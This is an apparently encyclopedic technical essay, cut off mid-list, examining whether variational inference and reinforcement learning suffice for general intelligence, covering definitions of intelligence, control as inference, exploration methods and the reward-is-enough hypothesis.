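# Whether Variational Inference and Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for General Intelligence

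## What the question asks and the concepts behind it

Variational inference and reinforcement learning are two general-purpose methods in machine learning. Variational inference fits a probability model of the world to data and estimates which hidden causes probably produced the observations. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves behaviour through trial, error and reward. Together they seem to cover much of what a mind does, namely working out the state of the world and deciding how to act. Some researchers conclude that one or both of these methods are enough for general intelligence. Others think a system also needs a particular architecture, built-in knowledge, or the ability to keep learning for as long as it is used.

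This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the meaning of terms. "General intelligence" has no settled definition, and "suffices" can mean at least three things.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six candidate definitions, from IQ scores to predictive ability. Chen finds none of them fully satisfactory and proposes a definition that combines predicting the future accurately with benefiting from the predictions. Two definitions from computer science are more useful for judging learning methods because each comes with a formula.

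Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and other experts and distilled them into one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and a numerical reward. Their measure of an agent $\pi$ is

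$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments $\mu$ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about a thousandth and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth.

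The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, which suggests that a preference for simple explanations is part of what people mean by intelligence. The formula also ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it does nothing useful outside chess, and a crude program that only tabulates which actions have led to reward scores higher. Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$ exactly, since no program computes $K$, and the agent that maximises it, AIXI, is also a theoretical ideal.

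*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving more weight to the simple ones.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring skill at all unless one also asks where the skill came from. With unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can "buy" any level of performance for a system that generalises poorly. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills:

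$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right].$$

The average covers a chosen scope of tasks $T$. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is how much the evaluator values solving it. $C$ is a possible course of training that ends in success, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability. The numerator of the fraction, generalisation difficulty, is the share of a good solution that someone would still have to write from scratch even with the untrained system and the shortest program that is perfect on the training examples. The denominator adds the relevant information the system started with (priors, $P_T$) to the relevant new information it received in training (experience, $E_{T,C}$). If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that needed twice the combined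 priors and experience scores half as much.

An example from Chollet shows what the numerator measures. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, −0.1, is true, so this rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires keeping more information than the shortest summary of the past does, which fits poorly with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor.

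The choice of definition changes what would count as success. A system might become excellent at thousands of tasks after practice equal to many human lifetimes. That practice doesn't lower its score under Legg and Hutter's formula, which leaves out how the agent acquired its abilities before the measurement began. Chollet's formula puts all of the practice in the denominator, so it lowers the score. The reply that enough data and computation will produce general intelligence is therefore promising under Legg and Hutter's definition but nearly irrelevant under Chollet's. The definitions also differ in scope. Legg and Hutter include every computable environment, and they wonder whether humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, would score very highly. Chollet limits the measure to tasks that matter to people. He built a set of puzzles on that basis, the Abstraction and Reasoning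 Corpus, which began a series of benchmarks that now extends to ARC-AGI-3.

Chollet does not offer the formula as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but grants that such efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself. A working definition has to allow for both ideas, so general intelligence here means the ability to reach goals, or to acquire new skills efficiently, across a very wide range of tasks.

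### Variational inference

Variational inference begins with a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. Write $s$ for the hidden cause and $o$ for the observation. The model has two parts: a prior $p(s)$, which gives the probability of each cause before anyone looks, and a likelihood $p(o|s)$, which gives the probability of the observation under each cause. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each cause after the observation:

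$$p(s|o) = \frac{p(o|s)\,p(s)}{p(o)}, \qquad p(o) = \sum_s p(o|s)\,p(s).$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule, known as the evidence, is hard to compute because it sums over every possible combination of causes, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting $n$ data points into $K$ clusters, where the sum has $K^n$ terms. With three clusters and fifty points, that is about $7 \times 10^{23}$ terms.

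The way round this is to stop calculating the posterior and search for a good stand-in. One picks a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member $q(s)$ closest to the posterior, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. That divergence contains the unknown posterior, but substituting Bayes' rule isolates the troublesome part:

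$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)\big] = \sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(s|o)} = \underbrace{\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(o,s)}}_{F} + \log p(o).$$

The quantity $F$ is the variational free energy. It involves only $q$ and the joint probability $p(o,s) = p(o|s)\,p(s)$, both of which are available. Rearranging gives

$$F = -\log p(o) + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)\big].$$

Since the KL term is never negative, $F$ is an upper bound on the negative log evidence, which is large when the observation is improbable under the model. The evidence does not depend on $q$, so changing $q$ to lower $F$ always brings $q$ closer to the posterior. Machine learning researchers usually maximise $-F$, which they call the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

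Suppose the hidden cause is a leaking pipe and the observation is a damp patch on a wall. Let the prior probability of a leak be 0.2, and let damp appear with probability 0.9 if there is a leak and 0.3 if there is none. The evidence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the posterior probability of a leak is 0.18 / 0.42 = 0.429. The negative log evidence (natural logarithm) is 0.868, and no choice of $q$ can make the free energy $F$ lower than this. The table splits $F$ into two terms, which measure how far the belief $q$ has moved from the prior and how badly it accounts for the damp. Rounding affects the last digit.

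| Belief in a leak, $q$ | Distance from prior | Misfit to observation | Free energy | KL from true posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (unchanged) | 0 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 (too far) | 0.223 | 0.655 | 0.878 | 0.010 |
| 0.429 (posterior) | 0.134 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0 |

Keeping the belief at 0.2 costs 0.117 more than the minimum, and that excess is exactly the KL divergence from the true posterior.

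In this toy case the search covers every possible belief and so recovers Bayes' rule. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, makes the general point that minimising free energy with no restriction on $q$ is equivalent to exact Bayesian inference. Practical applications restrict $q$, for instance by treating the hidden causes as independent, and the restriction introduces systematic errors. Blei and colleagues note that variational methods generally understate how uncertain the posterior is. The main alternative, drawing random samples from the posterior, eventually converges on the right answer but tends to be slower.

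The same bound can also be used to train the generative model. *Variational Inference for Model-Free and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Leibfried, 2022) describes current practice as adjusting the parameters of $q$ and the generative model together. This lets variational inference learn how the world works as well as interpret data.

### Reinforcement learning

RL starts from a different problem, that of choosing actions that affect what happens next. At each step the agent takes an action, which changes the state of the environment, and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given states. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, usually with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. The aim is to find a policy with the highest possible value.

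Legg and Hutter give a playground example, used here with rescaled numbers, in which an agent stands at the bottom of a slide. Resting there earns 1 point. Climbing earns nothing, but from the top the agent always slides down on the next step and earns 16. If $\gamma$ is one half, an agent that looks only at the next reward rests forever, and its discounted total is 2. For the best policy, the value of each state must equal the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, a condition known as Bellman's equation. Solving it gives the bottom a value of 10.67 and the top 21.33. The agent should climb, because climbing from the bottom is worth 0 + ½ × 21.33 = 10.67, while resting once and following the best policy afterwards is worth 1 + ½ × 10.67 = 6.33.

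That calculation presupposes knowledge of the rules. RL proper deals with an agent that lacks it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, surveys the main approaches, of which Q-learning is among the simplest. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and after every step moves the estimate some fraction $\eta$ of the way towards what it has just experienced:

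$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the new state. Suppose all estimates start at zero, $\eta$ is one half, and the agent happens to climb first. The slide down then lifts the estimate for the top to 8. The next climb, which itself earns nothing, lifts the estimate for climbing to 2. Repetition carries the value of the distant reward back to the action that made it possible.

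An agent that happens to rest first will learn that resting gives some reward. If it always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will never climb or discover the 16 points. An agent has to try actions that look inferior to find out whether they are, which is known as the problem of exploration. A common remedy is to act at random a small fraction of the time.

Other RL methods adjust the policy directly, or learn a world model that predicts what follows from each action and use it to plan. Large problems need neural networks in place of tables. Agents also seldom see the full state. A robot in a maze sees one corridor, and many corridors look alike. In principle it should apply Bayes' rule to its whole history and act on the resulting belief about where it is, but Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable". So an RL agent in a realistic world already has an inference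 problem, however it solves it.

### Three things "suffices" can mean

The most modest claim is about the objective. It holds that anything that does extremely well at maximising reward, or at minimising free energy, in a rich enough world must have general intelligence, however it achieves this. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a claim of this kind their main hypothesis in *Reward is enough*, and describe it as "agnostic to the nature of the agent". Such a claim can be true without providing a way to build the agent.

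A bolder claim is that the learning method is enough, whatever architecture it trains. Silver and colleagues come close to this when they conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments will in practice develop general intelligence. But they don't extend the claim to every architecture, since they allow that the outcome depends on the learning algorithm and on inductive biases, the assumptions a learner brings to its data. Another of Legg and Hutter's toy environments shows why this qualification matters. It gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, and the agent observes only the reward. A learner that keeps statistics on single actions cannot represent "do the opposite of last time", however long it trains. The same kind of learner can learn this rule if it has a record of its last two steps.

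The most demanding claim adds that the method will work with data and computation that people can obtain. Suppose the slide's single climb is replaced with a ladder of 30 rungs, any pause drops the agent back to the ground, and the only reward comes from reaching the top. The best policy is to climb without pausing. Random exploration will eventually find it, but an agent that chooses between climbing and pausing at random reaches the top in about one attempt in a billion. RL is then sufficient in principle, meaning with unlimited data and computation, but quite possibly insufficient in practice. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others. A proof that assumes unlimited computation doesn't show how much the method needs, and a method can fail after a great deal of computation even if its objective is the right one.

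All three claims also leave some choices to the designer. Variational inference needs a prior, a likelihood and a family of approximations, but does not supply them. If the prior probability of a leak had been 0.5, the same damp patch would have given a posterior of 0.75, and the calculation would have been just as correct. Training can tune a model's parameters, but only within a model class that somebody has chosen. According to Blei and colleagues, using the bound to choose between model classes sometimes works in practice, though theory does not justify it. Gershman finds that the free energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that the brain works by minimising free energy, also makes different predictions depending on the assumptions added to it.

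RL leaves a different gap because, as Murphy notes, it relies on the user to define the reward. Even the discount factor can change what counts as good behaviour. On the single-climb slide, for example, resting forever becomes the best policy when $\gamma$ is below 1/15. RL also leaves open the form of the policy and of the agent's memory.

Most of the dispute is about what the methods leave unspecified. Silver and colleagues think the choice of reward may matter little, because pursuing almost any goal in a complex world requires much the same abilities. Chollet thinks the starting assumptions matter a great deal, and recommends that general systems hard-code some that humans appear to be born with, such as that objects persist and that other agents have goals. People may also agree about the result of every experiment but disagree about whether the methods suffice, because some treat a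 large neural network, its training data and a carefully written reward as the setting in which the methods operate, while others count them as additional ingredients.

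## How choosing actions can be written as inference

A standard way to turn choosing actions into inference is to assume that the agent has already succeeded and work out which actions it probably took. The agent then takes those actions. Researchers call this control as inference, and people on every side of the dispute use some version of it.

### Success as an observation

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the usual account. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions over $T$ steps, and let $p(\tau)$ be its probability when the agent draws its actions from a reference policy $\pi_0$, for example uniformly at random. Levine adds to each step a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ that records whether the step was "optimal", and makes the probability of a yes equal to the exponential of the reward:

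$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this needs rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward achieves that without changing which behaviour is best. Levine grants that the definition may look "peculiar and arbitrary". The reason for it appears when one conditions on success at every step, because Bayes' rule then gives

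$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}_{1:T} = 1) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

When the environment is deterministic and the reference policy is uniformly random, each possible trajectory's weight depends only on its total reward. Two extra points of reward make a trajectory about 7.4 times as probable, so the most probable trajectory is the best plan.

### Why unrestricted inference is over-optimistic

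When outcomes depend on chance, conditioning on success can favour an action with lower expected reward. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected reward is 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward chooses the safe action. But when we condition on success, the safe action has weight $e^1 = 2.72$ and the gamble has weight $0.1 \times e^5 + 0.9 \times e^0 = 15.74$, so the posterior probability of the gamble is 15.74 / 18.46, or 0.85.

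The arithmetic is correct, but it is the wrong basis for choosing an action. Most agents that succeed in this sense gambled, and a gambler who succeeded almost certainly won (the posterior probability of a win is 0.94). But an agent that has yet to choose still has a 0.1 probability of winning if it gambles.

Levine argues that the calculation treats the agent as able to influence its luck, with a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. In the example, an agent that could raise its probability of winning from 0.1 to 0.94 would expect a payoff of 4.714. The KL divergence between the altered and true probabilities is 1.958. Subtracting this penalty leaves 2.756, which is the logarithm of the gamble's weight.

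Emanuel Todorov defined a class of decision problems in which agents do have this power. As *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) describes it, the agent directly chooses a probability distribution over next states and incurs a penalty for departing from how the system moves when left alone. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper showed that the total cost in such problems is a single KL divergence. The best controlled behaviour is the uncontrolled behaviour reweighted by the exponential of minus the cost, so exact inference gives exact control. Kappen and colleagues make clear that this covers only a restricted class of problems. The class excludes, for example, a gambler with fair dice, who cannot change the odds of each roll.

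### Holding the world fixed

The remedy for other problems is to search only among distributions that leave the world's behaviour alone. Variational inference allows this because the user picks the family that $q$ comes from. Let $q(\tau)$ combine the true dynamics with a policy $\pi$ that is free to vary. The evidence is now success at every step, and the lower bound on its log probability is

$$\log p(\mathcal{O}_{1:T}=1) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|s_t)\big]\Big].$$

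The dynamics appear in both $q$ and $p$, so they cancel, leaving expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This is KL-regularised RL, which developers use to train language models on reward, with the pretrained model as the reference. If the reference policy is uniformly random, the penalty amounts to a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and the method is called maximum-entropy RL.

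In the example, the weights become $e^1 = 2.72$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.65$, and the agent plays safe with probability 0.62. It still gambles fairly often because of the entropy bonus. Dividing all rewards by a temperature, $\alpha$, controls how much that bonus matters. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the restricted method approaches ordinary RL.

| Method | Weight of safe action | Weight of gamble | Probability of playing safe |
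|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.72 | 15.74 | 0.15 |
| Dynamics fixed, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.72 | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| Unrestricted, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 22,026 | $5 \times 10^{20}$ | almost 0 |
| Dynamics fixed, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 22,026 | 148 | 0.993 |

Lowering the temperature makes the restricted method nearly perfect here and the unrestricted one hopeless.

Here, restricting $q$ makes the answer right, although such a restriction usually reduces accuracy. At $\alpha = 1$, the log evidence is 2.22 and the best restricted policy reaches a bound of 0.78, so its KL divergence from the true posterior is 1.44. A better approximation to that posterior would choose worse actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference and describes the framework as a form of computation rather than statistical inference.

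### Which kind of inference planning is

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had used "planning as inference" for several different calculations, none of which is exactly planning when the world is random. Switching from one to another therefore isn't enough to get the right answer without fixing the dynamics. Marginal inference, the kind used above, sums over all states and actions. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions while averaging over what the world might do.

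Marginal MAP picks a fixed sequence of actions, so it cannot represent a policy of looking first and then answering. For example, a coin lands in plain view, and the agent then earns a reward for naming the side that came up. An agent that looks first is always right, while any answer chosen in advance is right half the time.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues wrote all these calculations as variational problems with the same main term, which measures how well trajectories fit the dynamics and rewards. The problems differ only in which entropies they add to that term. Planning has its own combination, which includes the entropy of the world's response to each action but not that of the agent's choice. When the world is deterministic, MAP, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value. When it is random, marginal MAP generally gives a lower value than planning and is much harder to compute.

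This does not remove the risk-seeking by itself. The exact planning calculation values an action at $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda r}]$, where the parameter $\lambda$ multiplies the rewards. With $\lambda = 1$, the gamble is worth 2.76 and playing safe is worth 1, so the agent gambles. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the gamble is worth only 0.63, so the agent plays safe. The preference switches at about $\lambda = 0.3$. In general, planning inference maximises expected reward only in the limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

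To test the theory, the team generated 5,000 small random decision problems and varied how unpredictable they were. An approximate version of planning inference beat even exact versions of the alternatives on the most unpredictable problems, but exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than the approximation on nearly deterministic ones. Results were similar on six sets of tasks from a 2011 planning competition, where planning inference was competitive on the four nearly deterministic sets and clearly ahead of the best marginal MAP method on the two noisier ones. In another problem, the agent could give up some reward to reduce its need to react to events. The marginal MAP planner did so and earned 0.33, while the planning inference method kept its ability to react and earned 1.

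The entropy bonus can also make an agent prefer a worse action. *VIREL* (Fellows, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes a choice between an action that earns a reward of 1 and an action that earns nothing but leads to a state with many options, none of which earns anything either. Maximum-entropy RL rewards the agent for having options. With ten of them, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the paper's formula gives a probability of 0.75 that the agent takes the unrewarded route. Even picking the agent's most probable action would then be a mistake. A lower temperature would fix this case, but designers seldom know in advance how low it has to be.

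VIREL sets the temperature to the amount by which the agent's value estimates violate Bellman's equation, which correct estimates satisfy. The policy stays random while the estimates are inconsistent and settles on the best action as this error approaches zero. Fellows and colleagues prove that zero error is enough for optimal behaviour, assuming the network can represent the optimal values. They also show that a familiar RL scheme, which alternates between improving a policy and re-estimating its value, is a case of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. Their algorithms roughly matched two established methods on simple control tasks and did substantially better on complex ones.

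### One divergence for perception and action

So far the inference has been about actions in a world the agent already has a model of. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, tried to cover learning about the world with the same objective. Let $x$ be all the inputs the agent receives and $z$ everything else that is variable, such as its internal representations, its actions and the parameters of its world model. The actual distribution $p_\phi(x,z)$ describes what happens, and the agent can change parts of it through its parameters $\phi$. The target distribution $\tau(x,z)$ acts both as the agent's model of the world and as a statement of what it prefers. The agent minimises the divergence between the two:

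$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,\tau(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tau(x|z) - \ln p_\phi(x)\big].$$

If the inputs come from a fixed dataset, the agent cannot change $p_\phi(x)$, so the term that depends only on it is constant, and dropping it leaves the ordinary variational free energy. If the agent acts, its inputs depend on its actions, so the term has to stay. The agent then perceives by changing $z$ to fit the inputs and acts to make the inputs fit the target.

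Splitting the inputs into past and future gives an upper bound that contains several objectives researchers had usually studied separately. The terms about the past reward representing past inputs well. The terms about the future reward reaching preferred inputs, gaining information, and influencing future inputs, which researchers call empowerment. The target determines which of these terms appear. A target with a rich world model includes a drive to gain information, but maximum-entropy RL has no such drive because its target treats actions as unrelated to inputs, apart from the known dynamics and reward.

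Hafner and colleagues conjecture that agents with expressive enough world models might explore and adapt so well that task rewards become optional. The paper has no experiments, and its contribution is to show how existing objectives are related.

### Uncertainty about the world itself

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a simple problem to show a larger gap in the common formulation of control as inference. An agent has $N$ actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and the second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. All the others give slightly less than 1. The agent should try the second action once and then stick with whichever action is best. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the second action's reward from the start, is 0 if that reward is 2 and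 3 if it is −2, or 1.5 on average.

Soft Q-learning, a control-as-inference algorithm, uses each action's average reward, which is 0 for the unknown action. With 100 actions and a temperature of 0.2, it tries the unknown action about once in 14,600 attempts. Its regret grows with the number of irrelevant actions, even though trying them gives the agent no information.

The gamble and the unknown action can be written the same way, but they call for different treatment. A gambler who loses faces the same odds next time, whereas someone who tries the unknown action once knows its value from then on. Averaging over the outcomes is right for the gamble, but for the unknown action it leaves out the benefit of learning that value.

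As a remedy, O'Donoghue and colleagues propose K-learning, which brings back the optimistic average but applies it only to the agent's uncertainty about values. In this problem, the unknown action gets weight $\frac12 e^{2/\alpha} + \frac12 e^{-2/\alpha}$. With the same 100 actions and temperature, the agent now tries it with probability 0.43. In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus to each action's reward, shrinks that bonus as the agent gains experience with the action, and follows a set schedule for the temperature. Its average regret on the test problem is at most 2.2, compared with 2 for Thompson sampling, a classic method that draws one possible world from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true.

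The same thing happens when success takes many steps. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) considers a chain of $L$ states whose last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1. Each step carries a small penalty, and the agent can leave at any point. Soft Q-learning in effect chooses between continuing and leaving with equal probability at every state, so it needs on the order of $2^L$ episodes to reach the end for the first time. But setting out and then leaving partway cannot be optimal, whichever reward is at the end. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore compute the probability that an action is optimal given that the earlier actions were too. Their practical approximation, VAPOR, reaches the end in the first episode.

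More recent theory suggests that small differences between these objectives can lead to very different behaviour. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves that on some problems the standard softmax forms of both control as inference and active inference, which adds information gain to reward, keep losing reward at a constant rate however long they run. K-learning and VAPOR, by contrast, are guaranteed to have shrinking average losses per episode. Kandemir and Çelikok obtain such a guarantee for active inference by using a suitably scaled square root of the information gain, because the information gain itself shrinks faster than the agent's errors.

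### What a formal equivalence shows

The translation narrows the dispute. With a suitable likelihood and a restricted $q$, minimising variational free energy is the same as maximising reward plus entropy, and lowering the temperature gives ordinary RL. "Variational inference alone" and "variational inference plus RL" therefore differ little as objectives, and a proof that one was sufficient in principle would largely carry over to the other. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten and van de Laar, 2026) shows that the score active inference gives to plans can also be written as a variational free energy, provided one adds special priors. These depend on the beliefs the agent is still computing, so they are priors only in a loose sense. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) adds that proper planning with this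 score also needs the entropy correction that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues identified.

However, "variational inference alone" gets this result by putting RL's reward in the likelihood, and somebody still has to write that reward. No agent observes $\mathcal{O}_t$, which Leibfried calls an artificial variable. Without $\mathcal{O}_t$, there is nothing to condition on, and the posterior over actions is the reference policy.

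The broadest version of the framework also fits too many systems to count as evidence. Hafner and colleagues note that a KL objective can trivially describe any system that has reached a steady state, if the target is the system's actual behaviour. For example, an agent that stays at the foot of the playground slide forever minimises its divergence from a target in which agents stay there forever. If foolish agents fit the description as well as intelligent ones, fitting it cannot be what makes an agent intelligent.

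Restating action choice as inference also adds no capability. Rewriting the reward as a log probability doesn't make the 30-rung ladder any easier to climb by random exploration. In a small problem with known rules, the exact planning inference of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues reduces to the usual Bellman updates. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) makes the related point that once the dynamics are fixed, a regularised control problem remains, which people solve with dynamic programming or step-by-step policy improvement, much as before.

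A change of notation can still help people find better algorithms. Kappen and colleagues applied approximate inference to stacking blocks, where exact inference needed about 15 gigabytes of memory for four blocks and six locations. One approximation found a correct plan in every goal-directed test they ran, though a simpler one often failed to converge. Todorov's formulation lets people combine solutions to old tasks into an optimal solution for certain new ones without further training. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) applies control as inference to restless bandits, problems in which the payoffs of several options keep changing whether or not the agent tries them. The optimal choice depends on the state of all the options together, but the inference version scores each option separately. These gains come from a good approximation or a more convenient problem, not from the equivalence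 alone.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also point out that RL was already an inference problem. An agent that applied Bayes' rule to everything it might do and observe in future would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile. The computation this requires grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks, so it is infeasible in all but the simplest cases. Control as inference is popular partly because it needs much less computation, and it works very well where exploration is not the main difficulty. But it saves that computation by leaving out the value of learning. Whether an agent can recover enough of that value with a reasonable amount of computation depends on the approximation it uses.

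## The view that maximising reward is enough

Even when choosing actions is written as inference, somebody has to supply the reward. Silver and three colleagues, all then at the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued that almost any reward will do if the world is complicated enough. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis treats intelligence, and abilities such as perception, language and social skill, as means by which an agent maximises reward in its environment. They opposed the practice of giving each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures correctly for vision or parsing sentences for language.

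### The argument, starting from a hungry squirrel

Suppose a squirrel's only reward is a full stomach. It needs perception to recognise good nuts, motor control to handle them on branches in wind and snow, planning to choose where to store them, and memory to find them again. Other animals steal from these stores, so a squirrel that can bluff about where its nuts are will eat better. Memory and bluffing develop because they help the squirrel eat in the environment where it lives, even though neither was set as a goal.

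Silver and colleagues generalise from cases like this. In the same forest, they argue, other rewards such as avoiding pain or living longer would call for much the same abilities. They also imagine an agent that earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and even set up a company. A long life in such a varied world also keeps bringing new situations, so an agent that does very well at one goal must be able to reach a vast range of subgoals, which is close to what people mean by general intelligence. Since trial and error is the most general way to learn to maximise reward, they conclude that a powerful enough RL agent in such a world would acquire these abilities.

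The first step of this argument is nearly true by definition. If squirrels that bluff eat more, then a squirrel that eats as much as possible bluffs. The argument also assumes that the real world calls for general intelligence under almost any goal, and that a learner can get close enough to the maximum for this to matter. Either assumption could be false. Squirrels are a reason to doubt the second. They live in the same world as people and also need food, but they don't build machines to harvest nuts, because they can feed themselves well enough without them. A pebble collector might likewise settle for walking along the beach, since a quarrying company would yield no pebbles in its early years.

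The main evidence in the 2021 paper is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. Its reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this reward alone, it learned to balance attack against defence in Go and found new opening sequences. Earlier Go programmers had treated openings and the balance of attack and defence as separate problems. The same algorithm learned different skills in chess. This is good evidence that one simple reward can produce many abilities that work together. It is much weaker evidence about the natural world, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the environments animals face.

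### What the hypothesis leaves open

Silver and colleagues call an agent good if it obtains a lot of reward, perhaps by "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". An agent that did so by using variational inference to work out the state of the world would qualify. The hypothesis therefore competes with other theories of what an agent should optimise, but it allows variational inference as a component.

"Reward is enough" also gives no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need, and it acknowledges that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Unlike AIXI, its agent has limited memory and has to act in real time, so a method that works only with unlimited computation would not qualify.

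They also don't define how rich an environment has to be to produce general intelligence. Go is evidently too simple and the human world is presumably rich enough, but they give no measure for cases in between, such as a video game or a detailed simulation. They expect an agent's particular environment to affect which abilities it develops but not whether it becomes intelligent, much as children grow up intelligent in every culture.

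Some knowledge can't come from an agent's own experience. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Silver and colleagues attribute such knowledge to evolution in animals and to designers in machines. They expect this built-in knowledge to matter less in richer worlds and longer lives, because an agent can't start with all the knowledge it might need. A person may need to know about polar bears or lions, depending on whether they are born in the Arctic or in Africa.

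"Reward is enough" argues more firmly that neither prediction nor imitation would be enough on its own. Prediction by itself gives an agent no basis for choosing actions, and a learner that only imitates is limited to roughly what its data contain. For example, a large record of squirrels gathering nuts probably wouldn't show a learner how to build a nut harvester.

### Which goals a reward can express

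Sutton's reward hypothesis, an older idea with a similar name, holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. It concerns what rewards can express, whereas the 2021 hypothesis concerns which abilities emerge when an agent pursues a reward. Either could be true without the other. Even if some human goals had no equivalent reward, an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might still develop general intelligence. And a reward could express a goal perfectly yet be impossible for any agent to learn from.

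Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when the older hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
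- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when the same chance of C is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

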